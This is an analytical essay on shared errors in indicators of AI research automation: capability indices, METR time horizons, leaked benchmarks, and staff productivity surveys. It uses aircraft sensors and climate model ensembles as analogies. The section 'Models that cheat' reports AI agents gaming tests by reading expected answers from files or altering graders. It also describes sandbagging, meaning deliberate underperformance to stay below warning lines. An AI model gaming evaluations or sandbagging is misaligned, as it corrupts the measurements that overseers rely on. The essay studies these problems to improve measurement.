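The aircraft had three sensors to measure its angle of attack, the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the sensors, and water got into at least two of them. The water froze at cruising altitude, leaving sensor 1 stuck at 4.2 degrees and sensor 2 at 3.8, both normal values for cruising flight. The two sensors had stopped almost simultaneously and at nearly the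 same angle, and the monitoring system gave no warning.

About forty minutes later, the crew began a check of the automatic protections that should prevent a stall. They slowed down at roughly 3,000 feet and waited for the protections to act, but the protections couldn't act because the sensors were blocked. The minimum speeds on the pilots' displays were also wrong, because the computers had calculated them from the same sensors. At 99 knots, the third sensor, which still worked, triggered a stall warning, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The recordings ended 62 seconds later. The blocked sensors were only part of the cause. The crew had improvised the check at a low altitude, and after the warning they did not correct the tail's horizontal stabiliser, which the automatic trim had moved fully nose-up.

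One correct sensor therefore could not keep the protections working when the other two agreed on a wrong value. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* describes a later case in which two sensors again stuck at similar values. The flight computer disregarded the correct third sensor because it was programmed to treat two similar readings as right. On the earlier aircraft, the same type of fault had prevented a necessary response. This time the false value was above the protection limit for the aircraft's speed, so the computer lowered the nose when there was no danger of a stall.

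A dashboard could fail in the same way if it required most of its indicators to agree before anyone acted. In the example with five alarms and a tenth of misses common-cause, a rule that at least three must sound would miss about 6% of accelerations, compared with 2% if any single alarm were enough. But the stricter rule would also reduce false alarms. If each alarm had a 5% chance of sounding falsely, independently of the others, responding to any one of them would give a false alarm 23% of the time, compared with about 0.1% if the government waited for three. Before a government dismisses a single alarm because the other indicators haven't sounded, it should at least check whether those indicators share a source.

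The aircraft also had a different kind of check, which compared two estimates of its weight. One computer used the angle of attack, and another used the takeoff weight and the fuel burned. The blocked sensors made these estimates diverge, and a cockpit screen displayed "CHECK GW" (gross weight), but the crew did not notice it. A similar comparison could work for AI research. If staff reported that AI had tripled the pace of progress while independently tested models kept improving at their old rate, the mismatch would at least show that one of the figures needed explaining.

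Aircraft engineers can improve such systems by testing them. They can turn a sensor to a known angle and read its output, or block two sensors and check whether the monitoring software detects the blockage. A directive from the US Department of Transportation required airlines to replace flight-control computers on several Airbus models with a standard that better detects blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. Nobody can test a laboratory's staff survey this way, because that would require setting the laboratory's research speedup to a known value, such as 2x, and comparing the survey results with it.

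### Climate models that share code

Climate scientists face a problem closer to the one in AI research, because nobody can yet check their projections. They often combine the results of many models and treat agreement among them as a sign of confidence. But research groups share ideas, data and even sections of code, so models with different names can be near-duplicates. Weighting every model equally can then bias the result, as Abramowitz and colleagues discussed in a 2019 review.

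Suppose seven out of ten climate models predict that a region will become drier, but four of those seven are close variants of one model. Counting the four variants as one model reduces the majority from 70% to 57% (four out of seven). But this gives the variants too little weight if their differences matter for rainfall, so scientists need to know what the models share as well as how many there are. The same applies to a dashboard where three of the five indicators are different summaries of one benchmark.

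Climate models have one large advantage over indicators of AI research automation, because scientists can run them over past decades and compare the results with measured temperatures and rainfall. This comparison exposes some errors, although a good match with the past does not guarantee good projections, especially if developers adjusted all the models to fit the same observations. Analysts have no measured history of research speedup to test their indicators against.

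### Why silence is harder to check than a warning

A warning lets officials find out which indicator crossed its line, examine the data behind it and look for other signs of an acceleration. If the warning is false, they may find a fault and repair it. A silent dashboard looks the same whether nothing has happened or all its alarms have failed, and it gives nobody a particular reason to investigate. On Flight 888T, the sensors had been stuck for about forty minutes before the stall warning sounded, and the crew had noticed nothing wrong with them.

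An alarm's false-alarm rate is also much easier to measure than its miss rate, because a false alarm can occur in any ordinary month but a miss can occur only during a real acceleration. To be 95% confident that a dashboard misses fewer than 2% of accelerations, a tester would need to see it catch about 150 in a row. Confirming the 0.03% miss rate that independence would imply would take more than 9,000, and a laboratory might double its pace of research only once or twice.

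In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli describe the same obstacle for aircraft software, where the required failure rates are extremely low. They argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently at that level of reliability, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

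This imbalance could make a dashboard trigger fewer warnings over time. People who have dealt with several false alarms will be tempted to raise the warning thresholds. They won't lower the thresholds after a missed acceleration unless they learn of the acceleration some other way, and by then a warning may be too late to be useful.

An analyst could partly test a dashboard by feeding it invented data with a known acceleration and checking whether the warnings appear. This would catch calculation errors or a badly chosen warning threshold. It would not show whether staff would notice a real acceleration, whether benchmarks that models have nearly saturated could still register one, or whether a laboratory would publish the relevant figures in time.

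Testing the dashboard completely would require a real acceleration, which is the danger it is meant to detect. The crew of Flight 888T faced a similar problem when they slowed an aircraft towards a stall to see whether its protections worked. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Airbus told crews in its manual to expect that the system might not work and to decide beforehand how to stop the check. Airbus also required an altitude of at least 10,000 feet, which would have left far more room to recover.

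## Benchmark scores and capability indices

Outsiders can check benchmark scores more easily than most other indicators of AI research automation. With access to a model, they can rerun a test and compare the results, which they can't do with a staff survey. But analysts often combine many scores into one measure of ability, and the best-known measures (Epoch AI's capability index, Anthropic's version of it and METR's time horizon) share tests, data and statistical methods.

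### How Epoch AI builds its index

A single benchmark is informative only for a while, because early models fail nearly every problem and a few years later the best models solve nearly all of them. A capability index combines easy and hard benchmarks so that analysts can compare models from different years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a method from item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Google DeepMind funded the underlying paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some DeepMind researchers helped write it, although Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as an independent product.

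Epoch AI starts by converting all scores to a scale from 0 to 1. It sets the score for random guessing to 0, and if it knows that some of a benchmark's problems are faulty, it sets the best achievable score to 1. For a model with results in several settings, it keeps the highest score on each benchmark. It then estimates three kinds of number together: a capability *C* for each model, a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, and a slope α for each benchmark. They are related by

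expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

A model should therefore score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more.

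Epoch AI infers the difficulties from the scores of models tested on several of the same benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and model A scores 90% on one and 20% on the other. By the formula, A's capability is 22 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 14 points below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are 36 points apart. If model B has been tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 50%, its capability must be 14 points above A's, and it should score about 97% on the easy benchmark. The real calculation does this for all models and benchmarks at once and produces a range of plausible values for each.

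The index's units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, according to its *FAQ*.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks used to rate 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of them itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for the other 14. Those 14 are mostly older tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K, that current models mastered long ago. The ratings of new models therefore depend much less on developers' reports than their share of the benchmarks might suggest.

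### How Anthropic's index differs

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software to produce its own index, AECI. AECI draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, according to *Epoch AI*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic runs the internal benchmarks and can include its unreleased models. Few models have results on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with ECI scores.

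The index is also less reliable when the benchmarks have so few models in common. In the example above, the estimate of how much harder one benchmark was than the other depended on model A alone. If Anthropic had trained A on tasks similar to those in the harder benchmark, that benchmark would look easier than it is, and B's rating would be too low.

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the company calculates AECI's error bars by recomputing the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This method shows how much the index depends on the choice of benchmarks, but it can't reveal an error that all of them share, because every selection would contain it. If most internal benchmarks favour the kind of coding that Anthropic trains its models to do, the error bars could be narrow but centred on the wrong value.

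Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AECI may contain many agentic coding tasks, in which a model works through a programming job by itself. Epoch AI found in *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) that most generations of Anthropic's Claude scored higher on software benchmarks than their general ECI would predict, and lower on mathematics. An index with more coding tasks than the general ECI would therefore rate Claude models more highly.

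METR used AECI in its November 2026 assessment but cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate real gains, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR measures how long skilled people take to complete each of its tasks, most of which involve software. It then has a model attempt every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the same form as Epoch AI's, but a task's difficulty is the logarithm of the human working time:

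chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.5, the formula gives a 73% chance of success on a one-hour task and 27% on a sixteen-hour task. The same model's 80% horizon would be about 35 minutes, so a time horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate.

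The result depends heavily on the human times. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR took them from a very small and unrepresentative group of people. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR timed generally skilled programmers, and that a specialist in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. If every human time were ten times too long, every time horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. Criticism of the human times therefore affects claims about what models can do now more than claims about how fast they are improving.

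METR's tasks are also tidier than most research. A program scores each one, none involves working with other people or AI agents, and few penalise a mistake heavily. Naam compares horizons predicted from capability indices with company data on real internal work, and finds the predictions more than thirty times too long at an 80% success rate.

| | ECI | AECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 59 benchmarks in many fields | Hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal | 228 tasks, mostly software |
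| Models | 264 | About 300, mostly from Epoch AI's data | Models that METR evaluates |
| Who runs the tests | Epoch AI and outside leaderboards, with developers' scores for older tests | Anthropic, for the internal tests | METR, usually with access supplied by the developer |
| Source of difficulty | Models' scores | Models' scores | Human working times |

METR's time horizon is one of the 59 inputs to ECI, so a mistake by METR affects both. AECI takes most of its models from Epoch AI's data and uses the same formula as ECI. All three measures depend heavily on tasks that a computer can grade.

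### Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Statisticians describe this pattern with a general factor, a single number per model that accounts for as much of the variation in scores as one number can. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that one factor explained about 80% of the variation among publicly available models on a group of standard benchmarks, and that three factors explained about 97%. METR compared nine benchmarks in fields such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving and found generally similar rates of improvement.

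A single capability score cannot show how a model's performance varies between fields, as Claude's does between software and mathematics. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single score with four separate skills, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, which makes it difficult to rank both on one scale.

The general factor could reflect real ability, since a model that reasons better and makes fewer mistakes should improve at almost everything. Correlation of this kind is harmless. But common training targets could produce the same pattern. Companies train their models heavily on mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers, and benchmark designers favour those subjects for the same reason. Scores would then rise together even if the models had improved much less at choosing research questions. Both explanations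 are probably partly true, and the scores alone can't separate them.

The strong correlation between indices and time horizons has the same ambiguity. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by abstatisticalconsulting, uses AECI values read off Anthropic's chart and finds that they explain more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon. But any two measures that rise steadily with each new model will correlate strongly, so this figure is weak evidence that both correctly show whether progress has recently sped up.

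A shared error matters most if it grows over time. If leaked answers raised every model's score on a benchmark by the same amount, the ECI calculation would mostly treat the benchmark as easier and leave the models' ratings unchanged. If newer models benefited more than older ones, the ECI would show progress that hadn't happened.

The effect on a model's rating also depends on how many benchmarks are inflated. Suppose Epoch AI rated a model using ten equally informative benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.15 and a true score near 50%. Inflating one score by ten percentage points would raise the model's rating by about 0.3 points. Inflating all ten by the same amount would raise it by about 2.7 points, equivalent to roughly half a doubling of the time horizon.

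### Leaked problems and faulty graders

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from GitHub, was for some time one of the main tests of coding ability. OpenAI audited it in February 2026 and concluded that it no longer measured that ability well. Some of the problems had appeared in frontier models' training data. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The Decoder reported these findings in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

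Leaked problems raise scores, because a model can reproduce a solution it has seen before, while faulty tests lower them by rejecting correct solutions. At least 82 of the 500 problems had faulty tests, so a model that solved everything correctly could still lose about 16 percentage points. A model that passes these tests may have remembered the accepted solutions.

A faulty test affects only its own benchmark and any index that uses that benchmark. In September, Epoch AI rated SWE-bench Verified, one of the 59 inputs to ECI, as "Flawed". Errors are also common in other well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the lower three tiers of the original FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and in 40% of those in the top tier. It now divides the old scores by the share of sound problems, so a raw score of 40% on the lower tiers counts as about 70%.

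METR's tests have had grading problems too. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, researchers found in January 2026 that in some tasks AI agents were told to reach a certain score and then penalised for aiming at it. This would make a model that follows instructions look less capable.

Leaks can affect every benchmark that draws on the same website. They are likely to grow over time because newer training data contains more discussion of old tests, so they are the more plausible cause of a false acceleration among the faults described here.

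### Tests that run out of hard problems

A benchmark saturates when the best models' scores are too high to distinguish between them. Under the ECI formula, the difference between scoring 48% and 52% on ARC-AGI corresponds to about 0.8 ECI points, while the difference between 95% and 99% corresponds to about 8. One or two lucky answers can therefore change a high-scoring model's estimated capability considerably.

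METR's tasks reached this stage in 2026. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. A month later, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans almost four doublings, so the apparent jump from earlier models could have been partly noise. The longest task takes a person 30 hours, and very few take more than 16. In May, METR said that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

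Anthropic had a similar problem with its own tests of AI research. It previously used them to rule out danger, since a model that failed them probably couldn't speed up research much. Claude Opus 5 exceeded the thresholds for top human performance on all but two of the tests. On one task, which involves rewriting code to run faster on specialised chips, it achieved a 449x speedup, while a 300x speedup corresponded to 40 hours of human effort. Anthropic concluded that the tests no longer showed that the model fell short of Anthropic's risk thresholds.

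Its conclusion that Opus 5 hadn't automated AI research rested instead on staff experience, AECI and internal measures of acceleration. So when benchmarks saturate, a dashboard can come to depend more on the laboratory's private data, even if nobody intends this.

Saturation makes scores understate ability, because a model can't score above 100% however much it improves. In a fitted measure such as the time horizon, it mainly adds uncertainty in both directions. Many tests also tend to saturate together, because the same new models take all of them. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed scores of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks.

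Adding harder tests helps for a time, and Epoch AI's index already includes second versions of several benchmarks. But *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in benchmark design. Problems of similar difficulty measure ability precisely over a narrow range. Spreading the same number of problems over a wide range leaves few at each level, which makes the results noisy. Epoch AI also rates a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, so it couldn't rate a model that had mastered nearly every benchmark.

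METR has tried a measure with no fixed maximum score, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is better value. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed, and gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already highly optimised record. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

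Those results are much smaller than a 449x speedup on a laboratory's own test. Some of the difference arises because METR had the models start from the speedrun's 78th record, and volunteers had probably found most of the easy improvements by then. In real research, too, most of the easy improvements have often already been found.

### Models that cheat

AI agents sometimes pass a test without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer in a file or altering the program that grades them. In an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that METR published in June 2026, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored this cheating. METR didn't consider the figures robust.

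The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At Epoch AI's original conversion rate of 5 ECI points per doubling, that would be about 23 points, more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The two higher figures also exceed the length of METR's longest task, so they depend on extending the fitted curve well beyond the data.

No rule for scoring attempts in which a model cheated fully solves the problem. Counting a cheat as a success raises the score by giving the model credit for work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure lowers the score, and may understate the ability of a model that could have done the task without cheating. An evaluator who leaves out the affected attempts has to assume that the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest. Cheating that evaluators don't notice counts as success by default,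 which also raises the score.

Cheating can affect many benchmarks at once, because a model brings the same habits to each test. The risk is greatest where an agent can run programs and explore files, as in most tests of software and research skills, and lower in multiple-choice exams. Models can also deliberately perform badly, which evaluators call sandbagging. METR's MALT dataset contains examples of both behaviours. Sandbagging would be the bigger problem for a dashboard meant to detect dangerous automation, because it could keep scores below a warning line.

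### Developers who report their own scores

A laboratory can raise its scores by training a model for particular benchmarks, choosing favourable test settings or publishing only its best results. These practices can affect every benchmark the laboratory considers important, although probably not obscure ones or those released after training.

Where both laboratory and outside scores exist, they sometimes agree closely. Xiaomi reported 83.7% for its MiMo-V2-Flash model on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the testing company Artificial Analysis measured 83.5%. OpenAI's 98% for Astra on FrontierMath also nearly matches the 97.6% on Epoch AI's corrected version of the test that QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

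Some scores differ more between developers and outside testers. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas Epoch AI got an average of 55% (±3 points) over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in test settings. Settings can affect scores even when one outside organization runs all the tests. The ARC Prize Foundation scored Astra at 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's memory, but at 62.7% with the standard software the foundation uses to compare companies.

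An index based on private tests is harder to check, but readers can compare its predictions with later measurements. abstatisticalconsulting used AECI to predict that Claude Mythos Preview would have an 80% time horizon of 5.5 hours. METR's chart later showed about 4 hours, according to Naam. The prediction was too high by about half a doubling, which is respectable for a private index. METR had tested an early version of the model, which may explain some of the gap.

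Independent testing is a good remedy for selective reporting. Epoch AI publishes its own results whether or not they favour the developer, and it uses leaderboards that do the same. OpenAI's announcement emphasised three nearly perfect scores, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra fourth on a general index from Artificial Analysis and last of the compared models on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. Even independent rankings depend on the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) had Astra tied for first on a later version of the same index.

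Rerunning a benchmark does little to detect training aimed at it. If a company has trained a model on thousands of problems like those in the test, an outside evaluator will get the same inflated score. Only new problems can reveal the inflation. When testers rebuilt ExploitBench from software flaws discovered in the previous three months, Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%. The new problems may have been harder, so the fall doesn't prove that OpenAI had trained for the old ones. A fairer test would also give both sets to people or older models and check whether their scores fell by as much.

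## Surveys of speedup and experiments that test them

Laboratories ask their researchers how much more they get done with AI, because benchmarks don't measure this. To answer, the researchers have to guess how the same work would have gone without AI. An experiment can replace that guess with a measurement by allowing people to use AI on some tasks and not on others.

### Developers who felt faster

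METR ran such an experiment in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on software they already knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks similar on average, so a difference in working time should come from the AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers thought afterwards that it had cut their working time by about 20%.

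The developers believed they were working at 1.25x their normal pace but were working at about 0.84x, so their estimates were too high by a factor of about 1.5. The slowdown is out of date because it concerns the tools of early 2025, but the gap between the developers' estimates and the measured result is still important. When METR (2026) reviewed the evidence in May 2026, it knew of no other study that had collected both self-reports and experimental results on the same quantity from the same people.

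Surveys have generally given higher speedup figures than experiments, but most of the experiments tested older AI tools than the surveys asked about. Some of the difference could therefore be due to real progress in the tools.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but the estimates suggest that AI had become more helpful since the first trial.

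METR nevertheless called its data only very weak evidence about the size of the change, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20 hours. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more developers unwilling to take part.

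Suppose a developer has nine four-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and one task that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. Over all ten tasks, AI reduces the total from 56 hours to 38, a saving of 32%. If the developer keeps the long task out of the experiment, the experiment will show no saving.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon their slowest tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look quicker than it is. Time was also hard to measure because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

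The argument for a lower bound depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI would help with most. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, since its developers misjudged even the direction of AI's average effect. But a developer who expects AI to speed up a particular task tenfold is unlikely to be completely wrong, so METR's interpretation seems reasonable.

People who like AI tools may be more willing to answer surveys about them, which would raise survey results, while their refusal to work without AI lowers experimental results. The gap between the two could then grow even if neither the true speedup nor anyone's judgement had changed.

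### A survey of 349 technical workers

METR's survey ran from February to April 2026. The 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked one question about speed and three about the value of respondents' work. For two of the value questions, respondents estimated how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.

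The median answer about speed was 3x. The medians for value were lower, between 1.4x and 2x depending on the question. Asked the same question about three dates, respondents put the increase in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027.

METR doubted that the true effects were this large. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it examined, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial and had corrected for overconfidence. They may also have overcorrected, or do work that AI helps with less. METR also examined the seven people who had reported gains of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. What two others described seemed beyond the abilities of current AI agents. A fifth appeared to have agents doing an impressive amount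 of work, but METR suspected that this had increased the quantity of output more than its value. METR had too little information to judge the other two.

The sample also has problems. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, but the response rate was much higher among METR's staff and contacts. METR paid about 70% of participants, which may have attracted some people without strong views on AI, but payment can't correct for everyone who ignored the email.

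Respondents' willingness to pay gives some support to their answers. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary for a month to keep their AI tools. METR considered this weak evidence, partly because employers usually get most of the benefit when workers become more productive. METR had also used Claude to estimate the salaries.

### What laboratory staff report

Anthropic has surveyed its own staff several times. In a 2025 survey, its engineers and researchers said they used Claude models in 60% of their work and reported a 50% gain in productivity. The questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, offered ranges such as getting 20–40% more done in the same time. In February 2026, 16 staff members estimated the productivity gain from Claude Opus 4.6, and their answers ranged from 30% to 700%.

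The best-known result comes from Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated that, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway, they produced around four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or the exact definition, but it still found large gains plausible.

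| Date | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers | Extra work done in the same time | 50% more |
| February 2026 | 16 Anthropic staff | Productivity gain with Claude Opus 4.6 | Mean of about 2.5x |
| March 2026 | 130 Anthropic research staff | Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI | Median of about 4x |
| April 2026 | 18 Anthropic staff | Whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer | 1 thought it already could |
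| February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers, surveyed by METR | Value of work with AI compared with no AI | Medians of 1.4x to 2x |
| February–April 2026 | The same 349 | Speed with AI compared with no AI | Median of 3x |

Mythos Preview looks less impressive in the poll of 18 people than in the 4x figure. Four of the 18 thought there was a 50% chance that it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its supporting software. Anthropic suspected that these answers would have been lower if it had discussed the question with respondents, because answers about the previous model had dropped after such discussions.

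Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises Anthropic for publishing the 4x figure without the exact question or the time people spent answering it. "4x" could mean that AI is as useful as everybody working four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. It could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which is a much weaker claim if people chose that work because AI was good at it. The article's guess for the first kind of gain is about 1.55x, with low confidence.

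### Many answers from one kind of source

A poll of 130 people has little sampling error but can still have a large shared error. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of independent respondents is 130/(1 + 129 × 0.2), or about five, and polling the entire company wouldn't raise it above five.

Psychologists and management researchers have studied a related problem, called common-method bias, for decades. *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (Podsakoff and colleagues, 2003) reviews how a method of measurement can create correlations between things that are unrelated or only weakly related. If employees rate both their job satisfaction and their manager's fairness in one questionnaire, those in a good mood may give high ratings to both. Some people also try to make their answers consistent, or give answers they think others will approve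 of. One remedy is to get the two measurements from different people or sources.

In 1959, Campbell and Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod test as a way to detect such problems. It requires measuring at least two traits (the things of interest), each with at least two methods. If the measurements are good, results for the same trait should agree across methods, and they should correlate more strongly than results for different traits measured by the same method.

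A laboratory could apply the test to its research teams. Suppose it wants to measure how much AI speeds up each team's coding and how much it improves the team's choice of experiments. It measures both with a staff survey and with controlled trials, and finds these (invented) correlations across teams:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Coding speedup, survey and trial | 0.3 |
| Choice of experiments, survey and trial | 0.2 |
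| Coding speedup and choice of experiments, both from the survey | 0.7 |
| Coding speedup and choice of experiments, both from trials | 0.1 |

The survey would fail because its two answers correlate strongly with each other but only weakly with the trials of the same things. The answers probably reflect each team's general enthusiasm for AI. Someone who saw only the survey might take the 0.7 correlation between the answers as a sign that AI was improving every part of research at once.

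No published study of AI research automation has the data for this test. The answers to METR's three value questions were moderately correlated, but all were self-reports by the same people, so a common bias could have affected them. METR acknowledged that it had little ability to check whether the perceptions were accurate. Its 2025 trial used two methods but measured only one trait.

Even the full test can miss an error that affects everyone in a company equally, because it raises every team's answers without changing the correlations between teams. Anthropic's researchers have an unusual amount in common. They work for the company that makes the tool they are judging, mostly use only that tool, and hear one another's opinions about it. METR describes the March poll as a Slack poll, so it ran on a workplace messaging service where staff may also discuss new models. The researchers also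 know Mythos Preview's benchmark results. If an employee answers "4x" partly because the model has just set several records, the poll partly repeats those results.

The same effect may have worked in the opposite direction among METR's staff, who had their own institution's slowdown result in mind and gave lower answers than everyone else. It is hard to tell which group was more accurate, but opinions within an organisation could plausibly affect both. METR recommends that laboratories survey managers or productivity researchers, who may give less biased answers about employees' gains. They would still work for the same company as those employees, so running the same survey at several companies would be a more useful check.

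### Why faster tasks can mean little extra value

People change what they work on when AI makes some tasks quicker. This task substitution can produce large reported speedups even if everyone answers honestly and accurately. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes three measures of the gain from AI: how much faster people do their old tasks, meaning the ones they would have chosen without AI; how much faster they do their new tasks, chosen knowing that AI is available; and how much more value they produce.

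METR gives the example of a software engineer who works eight hours a day, writing four documents and four code changes that take an hour each. AI then halves the time for a code change, and the engineer now does four documents and eight code changes a day. The old tasks would take six hours with AI, a gain of 33%. The new tasks would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

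The gain in value is between the other two because the engineer chooses tasks freely. With AI, the engineer could do all the old tasks and still have time left over, so value must rise by at least the gain on old tasks. But before AI, an engineer with twelve hours would not have chosen eight code changes and four documents, and could have produced the same value in less time. The gain on new tasks therefore overstates the gain in value. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) models this mathematically as a person dividing a fixed amount of time among tasks to maximise an objective. In practice the gains can fall in a different order, for example if people misjudge where AI helps.

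The gaps between the three measures grow as AI improves. If a code change took five hours before AI and takes one hour with it, the gains in METR's example become 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that people do only because AI has made it quick. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and AI has no effect on the other nine tenths. The speedup on that week's work is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9x, even if nobody needed the website.

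Records of real work can have the same problem. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated time savings of 1.5x to 13x for seven METR staff on tasks they did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound because the study covers only work that people had chosen to do with the agent.

Anthropic's question in March tried to exclude new tasks by asking about projects that staff would have worked on anyway. A careful answer would give the gain on old tasks, which is usually lower than the gain in value. But METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think about their current tasks instead. Those include many new ones, since 27% of the Claude-assisted work in the 2025 survey was work that people wouldn't otherwise have done.

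### From productive staff to faster progress

A real fourfold gain in researchers' productivity would speed up AI progress by less than fourfold, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Redwood Research's article assumes that algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If labour becomes four times more effective and computing power stays the same, algorithmic progress speeds up by 4^0.55, or about 2.15x. The article attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress goes about 1.75x faster. Doubling the overall pace would require researchers to be about 5.3 times as productive.

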